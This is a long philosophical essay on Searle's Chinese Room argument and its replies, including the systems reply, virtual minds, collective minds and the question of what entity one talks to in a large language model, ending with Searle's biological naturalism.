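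Copeland expected this move. He imagines that the researchers got the operator's liver to emulate a brain, with its own connections to the outside world, so that it could perform any mental task. But Searle would hardly agree that a liver understands something just because it emulates a brain, so an actual brain makes a better example. Suppose that surgeons put the living brain of a Chinese speaker into the operator's abdomen and give it a microphone and a loudspeaker. Searle held that brains cause understanding, so he would have to accept that something inside the operator understands Chinese even though the operator doesn't.

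Searle could reply that the second brain isn't really part of the operator, but belongs to somebody else living in his abdomen. That seems sensible. But a defender of the systems reply can likewise say that the mind that understands Chinese isn't part of the operator in the relevant sense, even though everything that sustains it is under his skin.

Most critics accept that the outdoor operator understands no Chinese, but Damper is less sure. He learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. He also argues that nobody knows what it would be like to perform a feat of memory so far beyond human ability, although Searle asks his readers to be certain about it. The second point is a good reason to be cautious about our intuitions here. The comparison with multiplication is weaker, as Damper partly admits,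 because a teacher helps the child connect the tables with real problems, whereas the operator never learns that his symbols have anything to do with hamburgers.

### Two minds in one head

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied to the memorised room the year Searle published it. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy held that Jekyll does, if he meets certain other conditions for understanding. In Stevenson's novel, Jekyll and Hyde seem to take turns with one body, whereas in Searle's story Hyde interprets a program that specifies Jekyll.

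Dennett made a similar suggestion in 1980, that the memorised room might contain two people in one body, or one person engulfed by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes similar views to David Cole, who imagined the conscious neurons, and to Block. On this view, the operator who memorises the rules becomes something like a person with multiple personalities, rather than becoming the system himself.

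Block gives the fullest account of how this would work. When the operator memorises the library and the scratch pad, these components become harder to see, but they still exist. When the program calls for moving a number from one register to another, he no longer copies it from one piece of paper to another, but between mental counterparts of those pieces. He does the processor's work and simulates all the other components. Block therefore argues that if the whole room understood Chinese before, the system the man now implements in his head understands it too.

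To separate the two minds, Block turns the simulation into a job with regular hours. From nine to five, the man responds to everything as the program dictates. If someone speaks English to him, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five he stops, and Chinese means nothing to him again. If the Chinese speaker decides to become a magician, his plans have to wait every evening until the man comes back to work. If the man decides to become a magician, he can quit, and the Chinese speaker disappears. The two minds would therefore be unequal, because the Chinese speaker exists only as long as the man keeps doing the job.

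Searle had anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language, and he replied that they are "not even remotely alike". He argued that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that the Chinese subsystem is merely the part of the English subsystem that shuffles symbols according to rules written in English.

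The Chinese subsystem does depend on the English one, as Block agrees and the story of the nine-to-five job illustrates, but we can't infer that it has no thoughts of its own. Searle's description fits the operator, who sees one squiggle after another and has no idea what they mean. The dispute is about whether there is also something that knows more than he does, and we can't settle that by describing the situation from his point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Haugeland accused Searle of confusing levels of description in this way. Searle asks what it would be like for him to consciously carry out the operations that are supposed to implement another mind. Haugeland answers that it doesn't matter what it would be like, because Searle would only be the implementer.

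Stevan Harnad is one of the few who think that the memorised room succeeds. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) observes that we normally can't check whether something else has a mind, because we would have to become that thing. Computationalism makes an exception possible. If a mental state is just a computational state, and it doesn't matter what the computer is made of, then Searle can get into the same computational state as the machine and see for himself whether he understands Chinese. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Searle finds that he doesn't understand Chinese and concludes that the machine doesn't either.

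The periscope shows Searle what is in his own mind. That would be enough if whoever runs a program had to have the mind it produces, but Block, McCarthy and the others deny this. Harnad regards their second mind as an ad hoc invention. He can't see why memorising a great many meaningless symbols should create another conscious being in someone's head, and he says such speculations could save even creationism. He concedes that they keep Searle's argument from being a proof, but he still thinks its conclusion is the only plausible prediction.

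The second mind seems better described as implausible than as ad hoc, because it follows from strong AI and doesn't have to be added to answer Searle. If running the right program is enough to produce understanding, then running it in a man's head produces understanding too, and since the man himself has none, something else must have it. Anyone who accepted strong AI was already committed to this, and the memorised room makes the commitment vivid. That may give someone who was already doubtful a good reason to give up strong AI, but a believer can accept the second mind without contradiction.

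Block isn't sure that the Chinese system is conscious, because consciousness might depend more on how a system implements its symbol processing than on the processing itself. He can therefore reject Searle's argument about understanding while sharing some of Searle's scepticism about consciousness. He also notes that Searle's principle connecting intentionality with consciousness, if correct, would support the argument. Harnad goes further and says that the argument's whole force depends on understanding being a conscious state that a person can detect and report. But even if it is, the operator can report only his own understanding. Block remarks that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

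### The 1982 exchange

Searle and Dennett argued about the systems reply in The New York Review of Books in June 1982. Searle had reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology by Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter that reprinted his paper with a critical commentary. He complained that they had misquoted him five times, writing "a few slips of paper" where he had written "bits of paper". Dennett apologised for the mistake but thought Searle's own phrase was also misleading, because a man with some bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a man alone. Dennett argued that a program that could converse like a native speaker would be enormous, more like a man together with the Library of Congress and all its staff. A system on that scale, he thought, might well have powers that none of its parts has.

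Searle had said in a private letter, which Dennett quoted from, that no amount of paper adds to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it did. The claim was that the whole system has new powers, not that the man acquires them.

Dennett and Searle had already argued about levels. Dennett had said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle replied that this was like saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." Dennett thought the example depended on the choice of verb, since a stomach digests pizza but doesn't eat or enjoy it. He thought it would be foolish to search a person for the part that enjoys pizza, and equally foolish to deny that a system understands Chinese because no part of it does.

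Searle replied that he had never inferred the system's ignorance from the ignorance of its parts. He accepted the distinction between the two levels and agreed that higher-level features, such as the liquidity of water, are common in nature. But he considered the distinction irrelevant because neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meaning to the Chinese symbols. He argued that if the man has only syntax, adding the Library of Congress just gives him more syntax.

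This is a better argument than the one from the man's ignorance, and it doesn't need the part-of principle. But Searle did not entirely give up that principle. In the same reply he quoted a passage from his review that repeats the memorised-room argument and has the same gap. The passage says that since the man doesn't understand Chinese and there is nothing in the system that isn't in the man, the system couldn't understand it either.

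The larger difficulty is that the new argument assumes what the room was supposed to support, that syntax isn't sufficient for meaning. If a critic says that the whole system might understand, and Searle answers that it can't because syntax isn't sufficient for meaning, then the man who knows no Chinese only illustrates that claim and no longer supports it. The claim may still be true, and Searle had other reasons for it, such as his story about reading the same symbols as chess moves or as stock market predictions.

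Searle said that neither Dennett nor anyone else had even begun to show how the system could attach a meaning to its symbols. Calling the system a higher level does not explain this. Critics owe him an explanation if they claim that the system understands, but not if they claim only that his argument fails to rule this out.

### Begging the question

In his 1980 paper, Searle accuses defenders of the systems reply of insisting "without argument that the system must understand Chinese". The only motive he could find for their claim was that the system passes the Turing test, meaning that people can't distinguish its answers from a human's. But he had offered the room as a reason to doubt that passing the test is enough for understanding, so they couldn't simply rely on the test in reply.

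This is a good objection to the positive claim, and Copeland accepts it. It has no force against the negative claim, which is not a claim that anything understands. Searle set out to refute strong AI with a counterexample. If the system might understand Chinese, for all he has shown, then he hasn't produced one. His critics can point this out without proving that the system does understand.

Block's position is between the two. He thinks we should regard the man as implementing a Chinese speaker to the extent that we find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible on empirical grounds. This doesn't beg the question, because those grounds are supposed to come from psychology and not from the thought experiment. But it means the systems reply adds no evidence for the theory.

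### Stomachs and thermostats

Searle also argued that the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. His stomach, he said, processes information under some description and instantiates any number of computer programs. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for a subsystem of him to understand Chinese, then his stomach, heart and liver must understand things too. He rejected the distinction that the stomach takes in food while the Chinese subsystem takes in information, because neither is information to the operator. The programmers outside treat the Chinese symbols as information, and nothing prevents them from treating food the same way.

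As it stands, this doesn't refute strong AI. Its adherents claim only that running the *right* program is sufficient for understanding. A stomach may implement some simple programs, but that gives us no reason to think it implements one for conversing in Chinese.

Searle needs the further claim that people could read a stomach's activity as a Chinese conversation if they chose to. McCarthy (1986), a set of notes on Searle, disputes the general idea behind this claim. Suppose we put the Chinese characters in dictionary order, assign successive English words to them alphabetically, and use this scheme to read a Chinese dialogue. The resulting English will obey no rules of syntax that anyone could state compactly. McCarthy connected this with code-breaking, in which a code-breaker can usually recognise the right key to a long message because wrong keys produce gibberish. Similarly, anyone trying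 to read a stomach's activity as sensible Chinese would probably need a codebook so long and arbitrary that the conversation would be in the codebook and not in the stomach.

This is also a problem for the story about chess and the stock market. It would be very hard to find a long stream of symbols that made sense as a Chinese conversation, a chess game and a market forecast. McCarthy's point shows that the structure of symbols rules out most of the meanings someone might try to give them, though it does not show that symbols have meanings of their own.

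Searle's stomach example reflected a broader worry that a science of the mind must be able to distinguish minds from other things, in a way that doesn't depend on the observer. He quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and commented that if this were true, the mind would be everywhere and strong AI could not tell us what is special about minds. McCarthy replied that he thought it useful to attribute beliefs to a machine only when that is the best way for someone to express what they know about it. For instance, we might tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared simple cases like the thermostat to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would have invented numbers just to deal with them.

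This would keep beliefs from being everywhere, but it doesn't meet Searle's demand that the difference between minds and other things be intrinsic to them. How useful it is to say that a thermostat has beliefs depends partly on what the people describing it know and what they want to do, not only on the thermostat itself.

### A modal version

Michael Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, agrees with Searle that the usual versions of the systems reply beg the question. Among these he includes one that most people wouldn't call a systems reply, in which the operator himself knows Chinese in some sense. Shaffer's own version is modal, meaning it concerns what is possible or necessary, and it doesn't claim that anything in the room understands Chinese.

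In Shaffer's reconstruction, Searle needs the premise that if the room's occupant lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer takes this to be a claim about all possible worlds. He then describes a world much like ours, except that its laws of nature allow meaning to emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The occupant of a room in that world might still know no Chinese because the syntax in her room wasn't rich enough, even though syntax of the right kind would be sufficient for meaning there. So the premise is false in at least one possible world, and to defend it Searle would have to show that such a world is impossible.

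Donald Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise and that Searle's argument does not contain the alleged error. Scope matters because "sufficient" can mean two things. In Shaffer's world, a special law ensures that meaning always accompanies rich syntax. In another world with the same syntax but no such law, the meaning would be missing. If "sufficient" means sufficient given the laws of Shaffer's world, he has his counterexample. But if it means sufficient by itself, whatever the laws are, then syntax isn't sufficient even in Shaffer's world, because meaning there also depends on the law.

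Strong AI as Searle defined it needs the second meaning, so Shaffer's world can't support it, any more than one of Broad's basic laws could. The example does leave open a more modest view, on which running certain programs reliably brings understanding with it in a world with the right kind of laws. Shaffer says that ours may be such a world, and he cites liquidity and chaotic phenomena to show that emergent properties are not strange. But physicists can explain liquidity by how molecules interact, without a special law that adds it. Meaning in Shaffer's world would be more like the smell of ammonia as Broad described it. Shaffer concludes that strong AI may not be as deflationary as it first appears, because its success could depend on how emergence applies to meaning.

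## Whether the bearer is a machine, a running process or a group

Suppose something in the Chinese Room understands Chinese, but the man inside doesn't. According to the systems reply, what understands is the whole system of the man, his books and his paper. Several of Searle's critics think the better candidate is a mind that comes into existence when the program runs and is identical with neither the man nor the whole room.

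### Virtual minds

Marvin Minsky, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher made this suggestion when Searle's paper appeared in 1980, and Tim Maudlin, Donald Perlis and David Cole later took it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the virtual mind reply. In computing, a virtual machine is a computer that exists only because another computer is running a program that does its work. A virtual mind would likewise exist only because something was running the right program.

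For comparison, one video game console can control two characters at once, a clever one who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither description fits the console.

With this reply, defenders of strong AI no longer have to claim that the computer or the system understands Chinese, only that running the program creates an understanding of Chinese. This matters for the memorised room, where Searle argued that the system couldn't understand Chinese because it was all inside a man who didn't. Someone who believes in virtual minds doesn't claim that the system understands, so their view doesn't depend on whether the system is inside the man or around him.

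Cole thought Searle made his case look better by saying so little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions, so if anyone means them, it is someone other than Searle.

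### One machine, two answerers

Cole's best-known argument adds a second language. A single program answers questions in Chinese and Korean, but the Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs and the Korean answers another. Each answerer denies knowing the other's language. In his 1990 comments on Cole, *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, the computer scientist William Rapaport stipulates that no information passes between the two halves of the program and sets out the argument formally. Below, *P*<sub>C</sub> and *P*<sub>K</sub> are the Chinese and Korean answerers, and *S* is whoever or whatever runs the program.

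1. *P*<sub>C</sub> and *P*<sub>K</sub> are different individuals.
2. *S* is identical with *P*<sub>C</sub> if and only if *S* is identical with *P*<sub>K</sub>, since nothing in the story favours either.
3. *S* can't be identical with both, because then they would be identical with each other.
4. So *S* is identical with neither.

The reasoning is valid, but it proves less than it seems to. An actor who plays Hamlet in the afternoon and Falstaff in the evening isn't identical with either of them, and we could prove it in the same four steps. That doesn't mean there are two extra people in the theatre. Step 1 takes it for granted that the answerers exist and differ, so the argument cannot show that running the program creates anyone. As Rapaport says, the story gives us *at most* two minds, and we need some other argument to show that there is any understanding at all. (He thought he had one.)

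The argument also doesn't show that the machine itself understands nothing. Rapaport thinks identity is the wrong relation to ask about, because *S* implements both answerers, and one thing can implement two. He thinks the computer might understand Chinese without understanding that it does. He imagines a student who computes greatest common divisors by following a complicated list of elementary steps, although she has never heard of a greatest common divisor. If asked whether she can compute one, she will say no. The Korean answerer could be making the same kind of mistake when it denies knowing Chinese, and its denial would then be no evidence of a second mind.

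We can't tell from the answers alone whether the room with two languages contains two minds or one machine in two roles, but the machine differs from an actor playing two roles. The actor has a mind of his own, and we explain both performances by what he remembers and wants. The room has no equivalent of the actor's mind. The operator doesn't understand what either answerer is saying, and the program contains no third set of beliefs from which it draws both sets of answers. If there is understanding in the room, it therefore seems better to count two subjects than one. Cole's conclusion depends on that condition, which the argument doesn't establish.

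The number of minds also depends on how separate the halves are. Rapaport points out that if the halves shared visual information, for example, the system would probably work out eventually that it knew both languages. A programmer could let the halves share one fact, a hundred, or all of them, and it is hard to believe that adding any particular fact would turn two minds into one.

### The process and whatever runs it

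Rapaport at first disagreed with Cole about what the answerers are, arguing that they are processes. In computer science, a process is a running program. It consists of the program's text and a "state vector", a record of which instruction comes next and what values the variables have. In the room with two languages, no information crosses between the halves, so we can separate the state vector into two. There are therefore two processes, even if there is only one program.

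He soon changed his mind. In a letter to Cole that April, he wrote that understanding is a process, but that the machine running the process is what *understands*, just as the pump is what pumps.

Rapaport's group had built a program called CASSIE, which ran on a system called SNePS. SNePS was written in the programming language Lisp, which ran on a physical computer. On his revised view, he held that if the machine at any of these levels understands English, so do all the machines below it, down to the hardware. In the Chinese Room the hardware is Searle, so Searle understands Chinese after all, at least while he is working. Rapaport compares him to someone who computes a standard deviation by pressing calculator buttons as instructed, without knowing what a standard deviation is.

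This stretches the meaning of "understand" a good deal. A person can compute something in complete ignorance because computing only requires going through suitable steps to the right result. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is like that. Rapaport admits that the operator would understand Chinese only "indirectly and ignorantly", which is close to what most people mean when they say he doesn't understand it.

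Rapaport ends by wondering whether it would be better to say only that adding is going on, and not who adds. He is echoing Bertrand Russell's complaint that Descartes was not entitled to the "I" in "I think". The virtual mind reply raises the same question, since "running the program creates understanding" leaves open whose understanding it is. But it is hard to make sense of understanding without someone who understands, and Cole's argument is about individuals, so it requires that there be someone who understands.

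### The operator as a go-between

In a 1996 book, David Chalmers calls the operator a "demon" who merely makes the right causal steps happen. Two mental systems might share the same physical space, one organised like the operator's brain and the other like the symbols he moves around. On this view, we can't learn what the second system is like from the operator's experiences. Cole adds that a new operator could replace Searle in the middle of a conversation. If the Chinese speaker survives the replacement, that speaker was never Searle.

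Some people who reject Searle's argument still think the operator's mind is relevant. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), the computer scientist Patrick Hayes maintains that Searle doesn't implement the program, because a real implementation has to be mindless and mechanical. Block replies that he sees no reason why a mindful implementation shouldn't be a real one. Block seems right. If the operator follows every rule correctly, the symbols change exactly as they would in a computer, and it would be odd if his being conscious stopped those changes from being a computation.

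Harnad rejects virtual minds. He thinks that people read a meaning into the symbols and then treat it as something they found there. *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (Harnad, 1990) compares this to projecting an interpretation onto a cup of tea leaves and then justifying it with more of the same interpretation. This is a fair warning against using a reading of the conversation to prove that same reading. But tea leaves can't answer a new question. A reader who takes the room's output for Chinese can ask something unexpected and find that the reading fails, so the interpretation isn't wholly the reader's invention, though it doesn't follow that there is a mind behind the output.

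In 2002, the physicist Roger Penrose objected to the idea of a "disembodied" understanding that arises from a person's work without affecting his consciousness. He imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found the idea very implausible. The example makes virtual minds sound strange, but proponents of virtual minds already accept that they are. The word "disembodied" is also unfair to them, since they think the virtual mind depends on the people and their symbols as much as any mind depends on a brain. We should expect no worker to notice anything, because each carries out only a tiny part of the program.

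Christian Kaernbach reported an experiment in 2005. He taught people the arithmetic of a finite field, a limited set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication, but replaced the numbers with letters. Participants started with a table of the rules and eventually memorised them, as Searle's operator does when he works outdoors. Those who didn't know what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no grasp of their meaning. Kaernbach then checked the pattern of their reaction times for signs that something in them understood the arithmetic anyway, and found none.

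The test is ingenious, but someone who believes in virtual minds can easily accept its result. Hardly anyone thinks a small table of letters is a program sufficient for understanding. And if the second mind exists only through the operator's steps, those steps should take him the same amount of time whether or not they create a mind.

### Brains, stomachs and persons

The virtual mind reply separates a mind from the thing that produces it. Some philosophers draw a similar distinction for humans and deny that brains understand anything. Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that seeing bean sprouts and understanding English are things that people do. On her view, a brain is the causal basis of a person's intelligence, and calling it the bearer is a category mistake, which means giving something a property that belongs to another kind of thing. Searle had imagined himself inside a robot, doing the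 work of its brain, and reported that he understood nothing. Boden replied that the candidate for understanding was the robot, not Searle in the role of its brain.

This issue underlies the pizza dispute, in which Searle compared understanding to digesting a pizza and Dennett compared it to enjoying one. Both examples are good, because verbs differ in whether a person does the thing by having a part that does it. A person digests by having a stomach that digests, and the stomach could do it in a laboratory dish. Nobody enjoys a pizza by having an organ that enjoys it, at least on Dennett's view. The dispute is about which kind of verb "understand" is, and examples using other verbs can't settle that.

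Searle did have a positive reason for locating minds in brains. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that conscious feelings such as thirst are "right there in the brain", as features of it at a higher level than the single neuron. But the location of a feeling doesn't settle who or what has it. Thirst could occur in the brain while the whole person is thirsty, just as a football goal happens at one end of the pitch but the whole team scores it.

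In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker turned this sort of point into a general charge against neuroscientists, who often write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They argue that such words make sense only when applied to a whole human being or animal, because our grounds for using them are what the whole creature says and does.

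Dennett and Searle both replied to Bennett and Hacker in print. Dennett agreed that full-blown beliefs belong to persons, but defended attributing weaker, belief-like states to parts of the brain when this helps explain what the person can do. Searle thought that Bennett and Hacker had confused the behaviour that gives us grounds for using a mental word with the mental state itself.

Usage also seems a weak basis for so strict a rule. Turing's generation used "computers" for people who did calculations for a living, and nobody now thinks it is nonsense to say that a machine computes. Even if the rule is right, it doesn't help the systems reply much. It would make it nonsense to ask whether the operator, as the room's processor, understands Chinese, but also to ask whether the room does, since the room isn't a living creature and doesn't behave much like one.

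### Crowds, and where a mind would end

If a system of man and paper could understand something, perhaps a crowd could too. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich used the idea before Searle, in the 1961 story "The Game", published under the name A. Dneprov. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium, each doing small calculations on binary numbers from a neighbour and passing on the results. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking is not thinking.

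That may be true, but the students' ignorance is no better evidence for it than the operator's ignorance. The students did translate the sentence together, but it is still unclear whether the group understood anything.

Ned Block's version, published in 1978, was about feeling. He imagined the people of China doing the work of the neurons in someone's brain. Each citizen has a list of telephone numbers and calls them whenever his own phone rings. The calls carry no messages, because only their pattern matters, and the lists reproduce the pattern of activity in the brain of a person who is in pain. According to functionalism, it seems, the nation would then be in pain even if every citizen felt fine. Block found that hard to believe, and most readers do. (Some theorists take groups much more seriously as candidates. In Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, the proposal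 is that consciousness arises from communication among many local models of the world, an idea that Stephen Fitz plans to study in simulations.)

Once crowds are candidates, we also have to say where a mind ends. Does the nation of China include the telephone engineers? If the whole nation is in pain, is the nation minus one citizen also in pain, and is that a second pain? Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, call this the boundary problem. They are interested in theories that assign each physical system a number for how conscious it is, based on its computational structure. Unless such a measure has further constraints, they argue, it runs into trouble in three ways:

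- If it counts a system as conscious, it will also count some of the system's parts.
- It will count the same system with something irrelevant added.
- It will count an arbitrary collection of conscious systems, such as a group of people, as one more conscious system.

Fekete and colleagues think it would be bizarre to accept all these minds. One could instead add a rule against overlapping minds, as Hilary Putnam did in 1967 when he stipulated that nothing that feels pain can be made up of parts that separately meet the conditions for feeling pain. This rule excludes the nation of China, but it looks arbitrary. Under it, Cole would have to conclude that he had never felt pain if his neurons turned out to be capable of it.

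A less arbitrary rule is to look for the subsets of a system's elements that score highest on the measure. Fekete and colleagues describe a "hot spot analysis" that does this by applying the measure to every subset. In a normal brain, the highest score should go to a network that covers most of the brain. In a split brain, where surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, there might be two peaks, one in each hemisphere, which would favour counting two minds. Integrated information theory includes a rule of this type, and counts only the most integrated of any overlapping candidates. The search would be impractical for large systems, since even a stadium of 1,400 students has 2<sup>1400</sup> subsets, a number with 422 digits. Fekete and colleagues object instead that the method is ad hoc. We have no independent way to check its results in unfamiliar cases.

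They would rather find properties that whole systems have regardless of who is observing them. They propose asking whether a part's possible behavior, not just its actual behavior, would differ if we considered it apart from the rest. The exclusive-or network is a small example. Its AND unit never receives two 0s, because the NAND unit outputs 1 whenever the OR unit outputs 0. On its own, the AND unit could receive any combination of inputs, so it has a wider range of possible histories outside the network than inside it. Nobody would call the network conscious for that reason. A test of this kind could at best tell us where a system's boundary is, and we would still need the theory of consciousness to explain what goes on inside it.

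### What one talks to in a language model

Cole's machine with two answerers was imaginary in 1990, but something like it is now in daily use. A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). A company can run the same model in a vast number of separate conversations, and its output in some will contradict its output in others. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that people ask whether "the AI" is afraid or suffers before asking whether the phrase refers to anything unified enough to be afraid or suffer.

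Several philosophers have since tried to say what it might pick out. Chalmers's answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He avoids assuming that this entity has a mind, but credits it with "quasi-beliefs", which a thing has if people can interpret its behaviour as though it had beliefs. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he admits that little is needed to have quasi-beliefs, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

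The main candidates, most of which appear in a survey by Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, are these:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's design and weights, considered as an abstract function | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | It may serve many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between data centres |
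| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | The service may switch to another model halfway through |
| Thread | A chain of processing steps, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the last | The steps may share little except the text |
| Persona | A stable character that the model adopts | One conversation may contain several |

Chalmers favours the thread, an unusual object because it consists only of the periods in which some machine is working on a reply. Between replies, nothing is running, though the text of the conversation still exists. If the thread believes anything during those gaps, it must do so in the way a sleeping person does.

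Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on consciousness, argued in 2025 that no single entity persists through a conversation with a language model. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, with only a written record of the conversation to link them. He compared this to a patient seeing a new doctor who has the old doctor's notes. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it instead to an online shopping cart, which has no dedicated piece of hardware either but still holds the customer's books the next day. This shows that a virtual thing can persist. But a cart only has to keep a list, while a virtual furnace can't heat a house, and we would need to know whether a mind is more like the cart or the furnace.

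Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing what happens inside the network. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results, and it looks up the relevant ones when it predicts later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, a prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on 64,000 connections to these stored results (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 tokens). Some of what these connections carry looks like planning. When Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line, and guided the line towards that word.

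The number of connections is less impressive than it sounds. If a conversation moves to a new server running the same model, the server usually recomputes the stored results from the text and gets practically the same ones. So the text and the weights already determine everything the connections carry, which is more or less what Birch said. But Beckmann and Butlin can fairly claim that the stored results have causal effects of their own. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had started talking as if it were conscious, and altered its stored results without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model said every time that it was a ghost in the machine when it had the original results, and that it was a language model when it had the altered ones.

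Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread, because a new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to build its own. On their view, one mind replaces another when the service switches models. Congdon challenges the thread view with a harder case, in which someone alternates between two models at every token. He expects the text would remain coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. For Beckmann and Butlin, such a conversation would presumably be a rapid succession of very short-lived minds.

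Personas again raise the question of whether to count minds or roles. Researchers had three models answer questions as each of 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation, and in all three the main dimension ran from the usual helpful assistant to figures like ghosts and demons. Beckmann and Butlin take this and related work as evidence that a few characters are stable enough to count as individuals, though they don't insist on it. One might also say that a single mind has changed its personality, as people say of the railway worker Phineas Gage after an iron rod went through his brain.

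Cole's argument somewhat supports that second description. His two answerers were good candidates for separate minds because no information passed between them. When a model drifts from one persona to another within a conversation, the later persona can access everything the earlier one stored. Beckmann and Butlin count this as a real drawback of treating them as two individuals. Two personas in separate conversations are much more like Cole's case.

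In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue, against both Birch and his critics, that a character belongs to the conversation and not to any model. On their account, the user and the model each keep track of what the other seems to think, and the character emerges from this exchange. Several models can therefore sustain one character, just as a series of men take the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

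Keeling and Street's argument relies on Dennett's view that a thing has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to predict what it does. They don't think every character meets this test. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, we can predict the game by attributing minds to the characters, but we do better to attribute minds only to the two players, because the players' beliefs and desires also explain what happens when they stop pretending. Keeling and Street think a language model is different because there is no player. On their view, the model has no coherent psychology apart from its characters, so the character's beliefs are the best explanation available.

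This is the reasoning that favoured two minds over two roles in Cole's room, and it has the same weak point. The absence of an actor shows that the character isn't somebody else's pretence, but it shows that the character has a mind only if being predictable in this way is enough for having one. Keeling and Street leave that question open. If they are right, the user, like the operator in the room, helps to sustain a mind whose beliefs he may not share.

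## The causal powers Searle gives to brains and denies to programs

People have minds, so if running the right program isn't enough to produce one, something else must be. Searle's answer in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) was the working brain. He held that processes in the brain cause mental phenomena, which are themselves features of the brain. He called this view biological naturalism, and thought that any educated person could have known it was true once serious work on the brain had begun.

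### A feature of the whole brain

Some kinds of thirst begin when the hormone angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. The firing makes the person feel thirsty. Searle used this example in 1990 to explain what he meant by saying that brains cause minds. In *Consciousness*, Searle (2000) describes a conscious state as a state that the brain is in, much as water can be in a liquid or a solid state. He denied that the feeling is a further substance that the neurons give off. Nobody can pick out one water molecule and say that it is wet. Likewise, as Searle observed in *The Problem of Consciousness*, nobody can point to one neuron and say that it is thinking about my grandmother.

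In the 1992 book, he sorts the features of a whole by what it takes to explain them from its elements:

- **Features fixed by arrangement.** Anyone who knows how the elements fit together, and sometimes how they relate to their surroundings, can work these out. Shape, weight and velocity are his examples.
- **Causally emergent features.** To explain these, we also need to know how the elements act on one another. Solidity, liquidity and transparency belong here, and so does consciousness. Searle labels them "emergent1".
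- **Features with powers of their own.** These would cause things that the interactions of the elements could not explain. Searle labels them "emergent2" and says he can't think of any.

Searle rejects emergent2 features on the grounds that causation is transitive. If neurons cause an experience and the experience causes an arm to rise, then the neurons cause the arm to rise. This doesn't quite rule out strong emergence. Suppose neurons produced an experience under one of Broad's basic laws, and the experience then affected other neurons in a way their ordinary interactions didn't account for. The first neurons would still be causes of whatever happened next. But Searle clearly didn't want consciousness to have what he called a life of its own.

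Searle thought consciousness differs from liquidity in one way. Once physicists knew that moving molecules make a gas feel hot, they redefined heat as the energy of that motion and treated the feeling as one of its effects. We could redefine pain as a pattern of neuron firings in the same way, but that would leave out the feeling, which is what interested us. Searle therefore held that neurons fully explain consciousness causally, but that consciousness isn't *nothing but* neurons firing. He thought this followed trivially from how people choose their definitions and had no deep consequences for science.

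So Searle accepted that wholes have features their parts lack. When the Churchlands suggested that a big enough Chinese gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, he agreed that this was possible, but said it would have nothing to do with computation. His own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness too, though he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. His dispute with the systems reply is therefore about which wholes have minds, and whether any of them has one because of its program. This is a large concession, because if the gym might have a mind for some other reason, the players' ignorance doesn't show that it has none.

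### Equal causal powers

Searle also had an argument about what any thinking machine would need. In the 1990 version it goes roughly like this:

1. Brains cause minds.
2. So anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains.
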